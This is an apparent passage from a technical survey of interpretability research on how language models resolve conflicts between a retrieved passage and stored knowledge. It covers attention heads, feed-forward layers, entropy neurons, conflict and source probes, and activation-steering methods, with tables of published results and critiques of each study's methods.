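There is strong causal evidence that some heads influence whether a model copies from context or recalls a stored fact. Reversing one of Pythia-1.4b's 384 heads changed most of its answers about capitals, and removing a small share of heads shifted the average answer in all eight models that Jin and colleagues tested. Many of these heads are in the later layers, but Gemma's L8H0 and L9H3 are in the first half of the network, so a search limited to late layers would miss some influential heads.

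A label such as "memory head" is less reliable because it describes what a head did in one set of prompts, often about capital cities and containing a single false sentence. If a head's effect differs between a base model and its instruct version, for example, the head may have changed, or it may just be receiving different input from earlier layers. Patching the head's input from one model into the other could help tell these explanations apart, if the two models represent information similarly.

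The number of heads in a model doesn't by itself explain its susceptibility to context. Among the eight models in the pruning tests, LLaMA2-13B gave the context answer least often for capitals, at 39.4%, and most often for official languages, at 98.4%, though it had the same number of heads in both tests. It may have stored the languages less firmly, or other heads may matter for them.

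## Feed-forward layers and neurons that tilt the outcome

Feed-forward layers, like attention heads, write to the last position. In each layer of a GPT-2 or Llama model, attention writes first, then the feed-forward layer reads the result and adds its own vector. Because a feed-forward layer works on one position at a time, it can only use information from other positions if attention has brought it there.

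That is enough to override an answer that attention has copied correctly from the passage. Suppose the heads at the last position have copied "Lyon", so that the gap between Lyon and Paris is +2.0. Later feed-forward layers detect "capital" and "France" in the stream and add 2.5 more to Paris than to Lyon. The gap falls to −0.5, and the model answers Paris.

### Two scores for copying and stored knowledge

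*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studied replies that contradict an accurate retrieved passage or add claims it doesn't support. Some of these replies involve no knowledge conflict, since the model may have had no stored answer and made something up. Most of the analysis used Llama-2-7B-chat and RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers and summaries in which people marked unsupported content.

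The external context score measures how closely the reply resembles what a head attends to. For one head and one token of the reply, the calculation has three steps:

1. Take the 10% of context tokens that receive the most attention from the head.
2. Average their vectors at the last layer.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between this average and the current token's last-layer vector. The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

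The parametric knowledge score compares the probability distributions that the logit lens gives just before and just after a feed-forward layer. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is the average of their distances from their midpoint. If a layer moves Lyon from 80% to 40% and Paris from 20% to 60%, the score is about 0.09. A layer that leaves the probabilities unchanged scores zero. Both scores are averages over all the tokens in the reply.

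Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 had higher context scores in truthful replies than in hallucinated ones. The heads with the largest differences tended to be copying heads, whose weights raise the score of whatever token they attend to. The later feed-forward layers had higher parametric knowledge scores in hallucinated replies.

A low context score could mean that an attention head attended to the wrong text, or that the model later lost the information the head had retrieved. To find out which, Sun, Zang and colleagues took hallucinated replies, identified the part of the document that received the most attention, and asked GPT-4o whether that part was relevant to the error. It was in 77.5% of cases, so the model had usually attended to the right text. The researchers suggest that copy suppression may explain the loss, in which case other attention heads would be responsible rather than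 feed-forward layers.

They also replaced the attention of 32 copying heads with noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Truthful replies were less probable after either change than after the same change to neighbouring components. This shows that these components matter, but a tenfold increase could disrupt a reply without adding any stored fact to it.

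The parametric knowledge score has a similar weakness because it measures how much a layer changes the prediction, but not in which direction. A layer that moved Lyon from 40% to 80% would score the same 0.09 as the layer that moved it down, although one supports the passage and the other supports memory. The score was also lower for truthful replies that the model could have given without the passage than for hallucinated ones. That is odd for a measure of stored knowledge, but it makes sense if attention had already largely determined the prediction and left the feed-forward layers little to change.

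Jeripity Venkata cites the two failures described in *ReDeEP* to explain why irrelevant text makes models lose their stored answers. Both failures would make a stored answer more likely, so they can't explain that effect.

### How well the scores detect errors

The detector sums the parametric knowledge scores of selected layers and the context scores of selected heads, multiplies each sum by its own constant, and subtracts the second result from the first. A high final score predicts a hallucination. The table shows the AUC on RAGTruth for the version that scores each token. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated reply scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful one, so guessing gives 0.5.

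| Model | Feed-forward score only | Attention score only | Both | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 | 0.729 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 | 0.709 |

The attention score performs nearly as well alone here as it does with the feed-forward score, which adds at most 0.02 to the AUC. On a second dataset, Dolly, the feed-forward score did better than the attention score for Llama-3, so which score is more useful depends on the material. A version that uses a separate embedding model to compare longer stretches of text did better on Dolly, with AUCs from 0.735 to 0.842.

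The detector's layer count also fits poorly with the idea that a few late layers inject stored facts. For Llama-3 on RAGTruth, the best token-level setting used three heads and 30 of the model's 32 feed-forward layers.

ReDeEP is designed on the assumption that the passage is correct, so a reply that copies a planted falsehood should get a low hallucination score. This matters when researchers use ReDeEP as a baseline for detecting poisoned passages.

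### Switching feed-forward layers off

In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) switched off eight feed-forward layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which they chose by counting the active neurons in each layer. A neuron here is one of the patterns that the layer's first matrix detects, and its activation is the strength of the match. In middle-to-late layers, more neurons were active when the model's stored answer contradicted the passage than when the two agreed. The same difference appeared in Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, typically between 60% and 85% of the way through the network.

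However, the labels came from answers the model gave without a passage. The comparison therefore separates cases by whether the model's stored answer agrees with the passage, not by whether its reply followed the passage.

Huang and colleagues set the eight layers' output to zero and then trained the altered model to follow passages. Their main test uses questions where the model's stored answer is wrong and the passage is right. The table shows results for each part of the method alone and for both together.

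| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Context answers | Memory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Eight layers off, no training | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Training only | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Both | 69.5% | 6.2% |

Without the training, switching the layers off reduces memory answers, which is good evidence that the layers support those answers. After the training, though, switching them off lowers the share of memory answers by less than one more percentage point and adds almost no context answers.

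The gain looks much larger on ConFiQA, a test with counterfactual passages. Averaged over its three parts, the share of answers that followed the passage rose from 15.2% to 69.8%, but ordinary fine-tuning with passages, without switching anything off, reached 67.1%. Because following these passages means accepting false claims, both increases would concern someone worried about planted text.

The study also tested switching off attention in the same eight layers. With the training included, this gave 68.4% context answers and 6.8% memory answers, compared with 69.5% and 6.2% for switching off the feed-forward layers. Switching off eight random feed-forward layers gave 67.7% and 7.2%. Huang and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers play the more central role in recall. The differences are small, and the comparison favours feed-forward layers because the researchers chose the eight layers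 by their feed-forward activity. The most important attention may be in other layers.

Switching the layers off also lowered accuracy on other tasks. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, accuracy was 9.9%, compared with 64.1% for an ordinary fine-tuned model. It returned to 63.7% when the researchers switched the layers back on, so an operator could leave them on and switch them off only when a passage is present. The paper treats the loss as a sign that suppressing stored knowledge works, but these problems include the numbers needed and mainly require reasoning, so the eight layers evidently do more than recall facts. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell only from 29.2% to 27.9%, but guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model had little accuracy to lose.

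The model still gave some stored answers after the treatment. In 11 of the 50 errors that the researchers examined, it returned to its own answer. The researchers asked each of those 11 questions five more times, and for eight of them the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

### Neurons that set confidence

An entropy neuron changes the entropy of the output probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, without favouring any particular token. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained how such neurons work in the last feed-forward layer in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on any logit. Entropy neurons write along these directions, making the stream larger without raising any token's score.

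The rescaling just before the unembedding then brings the stream back to a standard size, which shrinks everything else in it and so reduces the differences between logits. Calculations that treat the rescaling as fixed miss this effect. Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2-7B. When a model continues a repeated sequence, these neurons lower its confidence, which limits the loss if a confident prediction is wrong.

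If entropy neurons only rescale the logits, they can't change which answer ranks first. Halving every logit reduces a gap of +1.5 to +0.75 and cuts Lyon's share from 82% to 68%, but Lyon still ranks first.

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) tested whether certain last-layer neurons affect the choice between copying and recall. Each prompt gives a sentence and then repeats its beginning, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and the model always outputs its highest-scoring token. The researchers selected neurons whose output has a nearly uniform effect across the vocabulary and lies mostly along directions that don't affect the result of the unembedding. In Phi-1.5, 12 of 8,192 neurons met these criteria, or about 0.15% (the paper's text has 1.5%, but its table gives the figure per thousand). The number was similarly small in the other models.

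They replaced each selected neuron's activation with its average over the dataset and compared the result with those for 100 random sets of other neurons, each the same size. The table shows the share of all answers that changed type, then the share of each type that became context answers. Figures in brackets are averages for the random sets.

| Model | All answers changed | From neither answer to context | From memory to context |
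|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying. Removing these neurons changed more answers than removing 91% to 99% of the random sets did, depending on the model. But at most 1% of answers changed, and in four of the five models the clearest change was in replies that had matched neither answer. Removing the neurons turned memory answers into context answers more often than chance in only two models, clearly in Mistral and slightly in Phi-1.5. In Llama, 3.1% of the replies that had matched neither answer became memory answers, compared with 0.1% for random neurons, so the ablation led to some recall as well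 as copying.

The result also depends on the replacement value. When the researchers used each neuron's median activation instead of its average, the number of answers changed by replacing the entropy neurons' activations exceeded the number for only 84% of the random sets in Llama and 74.5% in Pythia.

### Whether attention still decides the contest

These findings need not conflict with the evidence that attention heads strongly affect the outcome. Copying depends on attention, but feed-forward layers can still make Paris more likely after the heads have run.

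Feed-forward layers supply much of what the model recalls about France, attention moves that information to the last position, and the entropy neurons in the final layer affect how strongly the model favors the leading answer. An intervention at any of these separate stages can change the final score for Paris. If removing an attention head makes Paris less likely, the head may only have been moving a fact that a feed-forward layer stores.

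It is less clear at which stage the eight layers in *ParamMute* act. They lie later in the network than the site Meng and colleagues linked to recall in GPT-2 XL, which suggests that they act after attention has moved the fact. But *ParamMute* switched them off at every position, so it could have weakened what the heads read at "France" as well as what the layers wrote at the last position. Switching the same layers off only at "France", and then only at the last position, could show which reduces the support for Paris.

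Two models with equally strong copying heads could therefore differ in susceptibility because their later feed-forward layers add different amounts of support for stored answers. Entropy neurons are a less likely explanation when a model always outputs its top token. They could matter more when a model samples its answers in proportion to their probabilities, as many chatbots do. Flattening the distribution would then make a model that favours Lyon give the context answer less often and a model that favours Paris give it more often, so the two rates would be closer than the models' logit gaps suggest.

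## Probes that detect a conflict from hidden states

Copying and recall can compete even if nothing in the model represents the contradiction between them. Some components could raise the score for Lyon while others raise the score for Paris, and the model would output whichever scored higher. Researchers train probes to test whether the model's hidden states also contain information about the contradiction, or about which answer the model will give.

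Papers use "conflict detection" for probes trained on different kinds of labels. The labels may record whether the passage contradicts the model's stored answer, which of the two answers the model gives, or whether the passage is false. The table shows how these labels can differ for the same example.

| Passage | Stored answer | Reply | Disagreement? | Source of reply | Passage false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
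| The capital of France is Lyon | Paris | Lyon | Yes | Passage | Yes |
| The capital of France is Lyon | Paris | Paris | Yes | Memory | Yes |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | Sydney | Canberra | Yes | Passage | No |
| A false claim about an unknown village | None | The false claim | No | Passage | Yes |

A conflict probe predicts whether the passage disagrees with the model's stored answer, and a source probe predicts which of the two the reply comes from. Neither shows whether the passage is false, because the stored answer may be wrong or missing. Classifiers for poisoned answers therefore need labels based on facts outside the model.

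### Training and testing a probe

A conflict probe is usually a logistic regression on the residual stream at one position and layer. In Llama-3-8B, that is a vector *h* of 4,096 numbers. The regression learns a weight for each number, written together as *w*, and a constant *b*:

probability of conflict = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

Here *w*·*h* means multiplying each number in *h* by its weight in *w* and adding the results. Suppose *h* has only two numbers, 2.0 and 1.0, the weights are 1.5 and −1.0, and the constant is −0.5. The sum is 3.0 − 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%.

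Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on new prompts if the two classes are the same size. Training a separate probe at every layer shows how deep in the network the property becomes readable.

### Where a disagreement becomes readable

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, probed Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B for knowledge conflicts. They gave the models each question twice, once with a passage supporting the stored answer and once with a passage contradicting it. The questions came from NQ-Swap (Longpre and colleagues' edited passages), ConflictQA (from Xie and colleagues) and Macnoise (another set of altered passages). The probes used activations from the last position of the prompt, just before the model outputs its answer.

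For Llama-3-8B on NQ-Swap, probe accuracy was at chance in the early layers, rose from about the 8th layer, peaked at about 90% around the 13th or 14th, and then fell slightly. Llama-2-7B showed the same pattern on all three datasets. After the peak, probes on the attention and feed-forward outputs did much worse than probes on the residual stream. Zhao and colleagues suggest that later layers add no further information about the conflict, in which case the residual stream may just carry forward what earlier layers added.

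Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2026), in *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, repeated the NQ-Swap experiment on Llama-3-8B and reached about 80% accuracy at layer 13. They cite the original result as about 85%, but the original paper gives 90%. Their penalty on large weights was twice the original, which might explain part of the difference. The two studies' results are closer on depth than on accuracy.

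Laraspata and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the same signal predicts hallucination. They reasoned that a wrong answer in the prompt should conflict with what the model knows. They showed Llama-3-8B questions paired with other models' answers, some of them hallucinated, and applied the conflict probes. The AUC stayed close to 0.5, and accuracy was lowest in roughly the layers where the probes detected conflicts best. In the reverse test, hallucination probes for Falcon-7B detected the NQ-Swap conflicts with only 52% accuracy.

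The researchers conclude that conflict signals don't explain hallucination. This may be right, but the probes were trained on questions with passages, while the new prompts contained a question and an answer, so the probes may have failed because the format was different. The researchers also assumed that Llama knew the correct answers. If it didn't know one, an invented answer would create no knowledge conflict.

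### Predicting which answer the model will give

Zhao and colleagues also trained source probes, using only the prompts with contradicting passages and labelling each by whether the model gave the context answer or the memory answer. In Llama-3-8B, these probes improved until about the 16th or 17th layer, slightly later than the conflict probes. They infer that the model selects a source after detecting the conflict. The order of the peaks is weak evidence for this, because the model's choice of source may just be harder to read in earlier layers.

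Values in the residual stream were also more uneven, with a few large and the rest small, when Llama-3-8B went on to give the context answer than when it gave the memory answer. This difference was clear from about layer 20 to layer 30. In Llama-2-7B, it started around layer 17.

Zhao and colleagues call this skewness and measured it in three ways, including the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. For example, the values 2, 2, 2 and 2 have a Gini index of 0, while 1, 1, 1 and 5, with the same total, have an index of 0.375. The overall size of the vectors did not differ significantly, and the attention and feed-forward outputs showed no clear pattern. Since the skewness in Llama-3-8B appears after the source becomes readable, it may be a result of the choice and not part of how the model makes it.

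In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) trained source probes on Phi-1.5, Pythia-1.4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using a wider range of facts. A typical prompt contains the false statement that Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan, followed by the start of the same sentence. They used false answers to which the model assigned very low probability. They probed attention and feed-forward activity instead of the residual stream, at the false answer, the repeated subject and the repeated relation.

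The best probe, out of many combinations of layer, position and component, reached 87% accuracy in the 15th layer of Pythia-1.4B at the words for the relation. This figure depends on which prompts the researchers kept when they balanced the classes. In some cases, accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 11 points across selections. Feed-forward activity predicted the source of the answer better than attention did.

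Tighidet and colleagues could also predict the source better than chance at the word "Japan", before the model had processed the unfinished sentence. They suggest that this could allow early detection of harmful passages. But the probe may be detecting how familiar the subject is. The models answered from memory more often about subjects that appear frequently in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. A probe could therefore predict the memory answer from Elvis's fame, without detecting any conflict.

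A source probe trained on one task may not work on another. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that a function in their own code was deprecated, and checked whether they still used it. They trained probes to predict which source the model used. The probes did well on the task they were trained on, but when they were trained on questions about capitals and Olympic winners and tested on code, their accuracy was mostly near 50%. The abstract describes the probes as detecting knowledge conflicts with up to 80.65% accuracy, a figure that comes from the best layers of the largest model.

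### A source probe trained without conflicts

If every training prompt contains a conflict, a probe meant to identify the source of an answer may instead learn something about how the model resolves conflicts. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) avoided this in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* by making only one source available at a time. They took Wikipedia passages and tested whether Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B could recall a name from each. If a model could, they removed the name from the passage so that it had to come from memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in so that the model had to copy it.

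A logistic regression that combined all the layers reached an F1 score of 0.91 to 0.92 at the first word of the reply. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Without retraining, the same probes fell to 0.77 to 0.81 on the conflict prompts that Tighidet and colleagues had used, but still did better than the earlier probes, which were trained on conflicts and scored 0.64 to 0.76.

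### Reading a conflict while the model writes

A conflict may arise partway through a model's written reasoning. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, trained probes that classify every token as it appears. They used about 7,500 reasoning texts from three models that accept images, two with 7 billion parameters and one with 11 billion. The probes distinguished conflicts between image and text, between image and stored knowledge, and between text and stored knowledge, the only one of the three usually called a knowledge conflict.

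Even there, the label records only whether the model repeats a falsehood from the prompt. GPT-5 marked words as a text–knowledge conflict when the model accepted a claim in the prompt that contradicted established facts. A response that rejected the claim as false would get no conflict label. The reference answers came from the TruthfulQA benchmark, not from the model's own memory, so the label doesn't show whether the prompt contradicts facts the model has stored.

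Tang and colleagues report headline AUCs of 0.93 to 0.99 for a linear probe, based on its highest score within each stretch of words that GPT-5 had marked afterwards. A system monitoring the text as it is generated wouldn't have those boundaries. On individual tokens, the probe correctly classified 88.7% of those without a conflict but missed 46.6% of those with one.

False alarms are a bigger problem than these rates suggest, because only about 4% to 7% of tokens involved a conflict. If 500 of 10,000 tokens did, the probe would correctly flag 267 of them and wrongly flag about 1,070 of the other 9,500, so only about one flag in five would be correct. The result shows that hidden states contain some information about conflicts while the model is writing, but a single flagged token is weak evidence of a conflict.

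The signal was clearest in layers 15 to 22 of the 28-layer models and around layer 39 of the 40-layer model. These depths aren't directly comparable with that of Zhao and colleagues' conflict signal, because the labels used here depend on what the model is writing.

### What else a probe could be reading

A probe will use anything that separates its classes, such as the wording of the prompt or the model's familiarity with the subject. The table lists the main precautions.

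| Study | Wording and style | Facts the model may not know | Overlap between training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Same example questions in every prompt | Asked each question without a passage | No shared questions |
| Laraspata and colleagues | Tests on three other datasets, one in 14 languages | Assumed the model knew the facts | Separate datasets for the hallucination tests |
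| Tighidet and colleagues | Tests on new types of relation; probe on the first token | Used the model's own answers, right or wrong | No similar subjects or answers |
| Bae and colleagues | Test on a different task | Used the model's own answers | Separate datasets for the transfer test |
| Brink and colleagues | Classifiers that see only the text; misleading passages | Three recall prompts per name | No shared Wikipedia articles |
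| Tang and colleagues | Three models; people checked 10% of the labels | Used benchmark answers | Separate test samples |

Wording is a particular problem for NQ-Swap because every passage in its conflict class has a swapped answer, while every passage in the other class is unaltered. A probe could learn to detect a name that doesn't fit its surroundings, such as Taiwan in a passage about the First World War, whether or not the model knows the right answer.

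The reproduction by Laraspata and colleagues makes this concern more serious because it used all 4,746 pairs in the dataset, apparently including questions that Llama-3-8B couldn't answer from memory. To test whether the probe is detecting the edit rather than a conflict, one could apply it to edited passages about facts the model doesn't know and see whether it still predicts a conflict.

Brink and colleagues measured wording cues by training classifiers on the passages alone. These scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the text contained some information about the source, but much less than the hidden states did. When they paired known facts with irrelevant passages, the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it was not simply labeling every answer given with a passage as copied. When an unrelated passage happened to contain the right answer, the probe's score fell to 0.72. A more complex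 probe's score fell to 0.54, close to chance, presumably because it had learned to detect repeated names.

Their training data also used known names for recall and unknown names for copying, so the probe might only have learned whether the model knew the name. They checked this with questions that the model could answer from either memory or the passage. The probe attributed 87% of those answers to the passage, although the model knew all of them.

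Tighidet and colleagues found that probe accuracy on the first token was about 50%, as they expected, because the model hasn't yet processed the false answer. But when the subject has several tokens, the model hasn't processed the full name either, so this check is less informative than it looks. A probe on the last token of the name, which still comes before the false answer, "Japan", would show how much of the result comes from familiarity with the subject.

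Entities shared between training and test prompts could inflate the accuracy that Bae and colleagues found within a single task. Their main question sets paired each of 30 facts with the answers to the other 29, making 870 prompts. A random split of such prompts would put most countries and capitals in both training and test, and the probe could memorise which countries the model tends to answer questions about from memory.

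In the multimodal study, each kind of conflict came from its own dataset with its own style of prompt. The text–knowledge prompts, for instance, all list wrong answers and then ask whether these are the reasons. At the level of whole texts, the probes identified this type of conflict perfectly in two of the models, but they may have been detecting the template. Similar results across three models, which Tang and colleagues cite as evidence against such artefacts, don't rule this out, because all three models were given the same templates.

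### Why a readable conflict may have no effect

Even an otherwise sound conflict probe with 90% accuracy could be detecting a by-product of the competition between copying and recall. The model's prediction is confident when the passage and the memory both support Paris, but less confident when one supports Paris and the other supports Lyon. The probe could detect this difference even if no later component used it to choose between the answers.

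A model's hidden states can also contain information that its replies don't reflect. In *Towards Knowledge Checking in Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2024), a classifier using Mistral's internal vectors detected contradictions between passages and stored knowledge with 91% accuracy. Prompting methods reached only 41% to 50%. With the simplest prompt, accuracy was 50% and recall was 99%, so the model must have given the same verdict almost every time. A model could therefore accept a planted falsehood even when its hidden states contain an easily readable signal of the conflict.

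Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge that their results are only correlations. A causal test would remove the component along the probe's direction from the residual stream and again measure the gap between the model's scores for Lyon and Paris. If the gap changed much more than after removing a random direction, some part of the later layers would depend on the removed information. If the gap didn't change, the model might still use the same information in another form, since a probe finds one direction that separates the classes and there may be others.

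Researchers can also test for an effect by adding a direction to the hidden states. Zhao and colleagues followed their probing study with steering based on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into many separate features. However, steering can fail even when probes detect a conflict well. In the multimodal study by Tang and colleagues, text–knowledge conflicts were among the easiest for probes to separate, but the rate of these conflicts in R1-Onevision-7B rose from 0.15 to 0.20 when the team added a learned direction meant to favour stored knowledge.

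## Steering a model between context and memory

Steering sets a value in a model's internal activity while the model runs, to see whether the answer changes, whereas a probe only reads the value. If a direction in the residual stream helps the model choose between Lyon and Paris, pushing the stream one way along it should produce Lyon, and pushing the other way should produce Paris. A direction found by a probe can fail this test, so one alternative is to choose the direction by its effect on the answer.

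### A direction for using or ignoring the passage

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, gave models a false passage, a question, and an instruction either to consider only the passage or to ignore it. If the passage says that the capital of France is Lyon, the right answer is Lyon under the first instruction and Paris under the second. Their metric, pair accuracy, counts a question as correct only if the model answers correctly under both instructions. A model that always copies from the passage therefore scores zero, although half its answers are correct.

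The main dataset covers 23 kinds of relation and includes fluent paragraphs that a language model wrote to support false answers. After fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 95% pair accuracy.

To find where the instruction takes effect, the researchers ran the same passage and question with each instruction and patched attention outputs at the last position from one run into the other. They started with the first layer and added later ones until the other run's answer became highly probable somewhere in the network. Then they removed layers from the patch, earliest first, for as long as that answer stayed highly probable. Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in both directions.

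Layers 12 to 16 seem to have carried only the instruction, with later layers retrieving the answer, because when the patch switched the model to the context answer, that answer stayed improbable until after layer 24.

Minder and colleagues also patched the feed-forward outputs of every layer at the last position, using two prompts with different memory answers. The new answer's probability peaked at 54%, compared with 86% at the same layer after patching attention in only seven layers. This supports the view that stored facts reach the last position mainly through attention.

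The next step was to find a single direction at layer 16 that carries the instruction. Call it *u*, a vector of length 1. The value of a residual stream *h* along this direction is *u*·*h*. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted *u* until replacing one run's value with the other's made the model follow the other run's instruction. They then removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value to a constant *c*:

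new *h* = *h* − (*u*·*h*)*u* + *cu*

For example, suppose the stream has only two numbers, (1, 2), and *u* is (0.6, 0.8). The value along *u* is 2.2. Setting it to −6 changes the stream to (−3.92, −4.56) and leaves the part perpendicular to *u* unchanged. In Llama, setting the value to 6 steered answers toward the passage, and setting it to −6 steered them toward memory.

Steering gave 83% pair accuracy, compared with 95% for written instructions. This is a large effect for an intervention that changes one of 4,096 dimensions in one layer.

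### Where the direction carried over

The same direction worked in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without fine-tuning, with a pair accuracy of 73%, much higher than the model achieved with written instructions. It also worked in the base model when the prompt contained ten worked examples, and it did better there than in the fine-tuned model where the researchers had found it.

Pair accuracy was 0% in the base model without examples, which Minder and colleagues attribute to the model's lack of instruction training. The direction may still have had an effect, because a pair counts as wrong if the model fails at either of the two settings. Steering was also fairly ineffective in a fine-tuned version of the base model, perhaps because its weights differed most from those of the fine-tuned instruct model.

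Steering also generalized to questions that need an extra step of reasoning and to arithmetic problems with a false premise. But the models were generally better at giving the context answer when they could copy it than when they had to work it out from the passage.

Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-7B each needed their own steering direction. Gemma's setting was −100 for memory and 150 for context, while Mistral's was 5 for memory and −5 for context, so raw values can't be compared between models.

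Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, applied the same method to conflicts between an image and stored knowledge, such as a picture of a watermelon with a red rind. In all six models, a narrow band of layers determined whether the model followed the image or its stored knowledge, but the depth of that band depended on the architecture. Directions they learned in fine-tuned models also improved control of the original models.

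### Editing separate features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to express a model's internal vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a large learned set. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable property, so a researcher can change that property without disturbing the others.

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, used these features in a method called SpARE. Unlike Minder and colleagues, they started from prompts that don't tell the model which source to use. For each layer, the method works as follows:

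1. Record the residual stream at the last position of many conflict prompts, and sort the records by whether the model gave the context answer or the memory answer.
2. Convert each record into feature activations, and calculate the mutual information between each feature and the type of answer.
3. Keep the features with the highest mutual information, and label each one by the type of answer for which its average activation is higher.
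4. On a new prompt, remove the features for the unwanted source and add those for the wanted one.

Mutual information measures how much knowing a feature's activation reduces uncertainty about whether the model answers from context or memory. Suppose a feature is active in 80 of 100 prompts that lead to context answers and in 20 of 100 that lead to memory answers. It provides about 0.28 bits of information, where 1 bit would remove all the uncertainty and 0 bits would remove none.

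SpARE bases the size of each edit on the features' current activations. Suppose we want the memory answer. If a context feature averages 3.0 when the model copies but is now at 2.0, SpARE subtracts only 2.0. If a memory feature is at 1.0 and its usual level is 4.0, SpARE adds 3.0. It then multiplies the combined change by a chosen strength and adds the result to the original stream. Rebuilding the whole stream from its features instead reduced accuracy to almost zero, because the autoencoder loses some information.

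The edits were in layers 13 to 16 of Llama-3-8B, 12 to 15 of Llama-2-7B, and 23 to 25 and 29 to 31 of Gemma-2-9B. The table shows how often each model gave the wanted answer on NQ-Swap. The second column of figures gives the best result among three earlier methods that also edit internal activity. The third gives the result when the prompt contained worked examples that follow the wanted source.

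| Model and wanted answer | No steering | Best earlier steering | Examples in prompt | SpARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, memory | 26.6% | 37.9% | 43.7% | 47.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, memory | 22.2% | 31.4% | 31.7% | 43.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, memory | 26.3% | 29.9% | 43.1% | 44.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, context | 42.7% | 57.1% | 73.4% | 77.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, context | 41.7% | 48.0% | 63.3% | 69.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, context | 46.0% | 61.5% | 70.2% | 73.8% |

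SpARE beat the earlier steering methods by 10 to 21 points here. Its lead over prompting with worked examples was often much smaller. When Gemma had to answer from memory, that lead was one point, well within the variation between runs.

All the methods changed context answers into memory answers less often than the reverse. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the models' general preference for the passage. Another possible reason is that the context answer is already in the prompt, whereas the model has to recall the memory answer, and weakening the passage's influence doesn't guarantee that it will. When the researchers only removed the features for the unwanted source, accuracy fell to zero in both directions, so the models gave neither answer.

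In the earlier probing study, a few values in the stream were much larger than the rest when a model gave the context answer. Steering Llama-3-8B towards the passage at layer 15 increased this skewness from layer 19 onwards, and steering it towards memory reduced it. This supports the view that the skewness results from the model's choice.

### Fewer features, chosen by their effects

Mutual information measures only correlation, and it doesn't reliably predict which features change answers. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) strengthened SpARE's context features one at a time in two layers of Gemma-2-9B. Most had little effect, but some changed more answers alone than all the selected features did together. In layer 30, the most effective feature ranked fairly low on mutual information.

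They instead map how features activate one another. To do this, they strengthen one feature, record the five features in each affected layer whose activation rises most, and draw an arrow to each. If a feature has many incoming arrows, many others help activate it. The method finds the layer where such features have the strongest effect and steers them together with similar features in earlier layers. In Gemma, this meant steering only eight features.

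Zhang and colleagues tested steering only towards the passage, on questions where the model had originally kept its answer from memory. Their method raised the average from SpARE's 57% to 67%, a gain of about ten percentage points, which they report as a relative gain of 18%. More than half of the gain came from Gemma on one dataset, where SpARE had done unusually badly. On conflict-free prompts that the models had already answered from the passage, accuracy stayed between 95% and 99% with the new method, compared with 77% to 95% with SpARE.

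Strengthening one of Gemma's key features in layer 28 made most attention heads in a later layer attend more to the answer's words in the passage. The feature apparently works at least partly by increasing attention to the passage, so strengthening it would also make the model more likely to repeat a falsehood planted there.

### Steering away from a false tool output

Resisting a falsehood requires steering in the other direction, towards memory. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) tried this with SpARE on false tool outputs, such as a lookup that names the wrong actor for a role in the series *M\*A\*S\*H*. They tested gemma-2-9b-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 40 cases for each direction.

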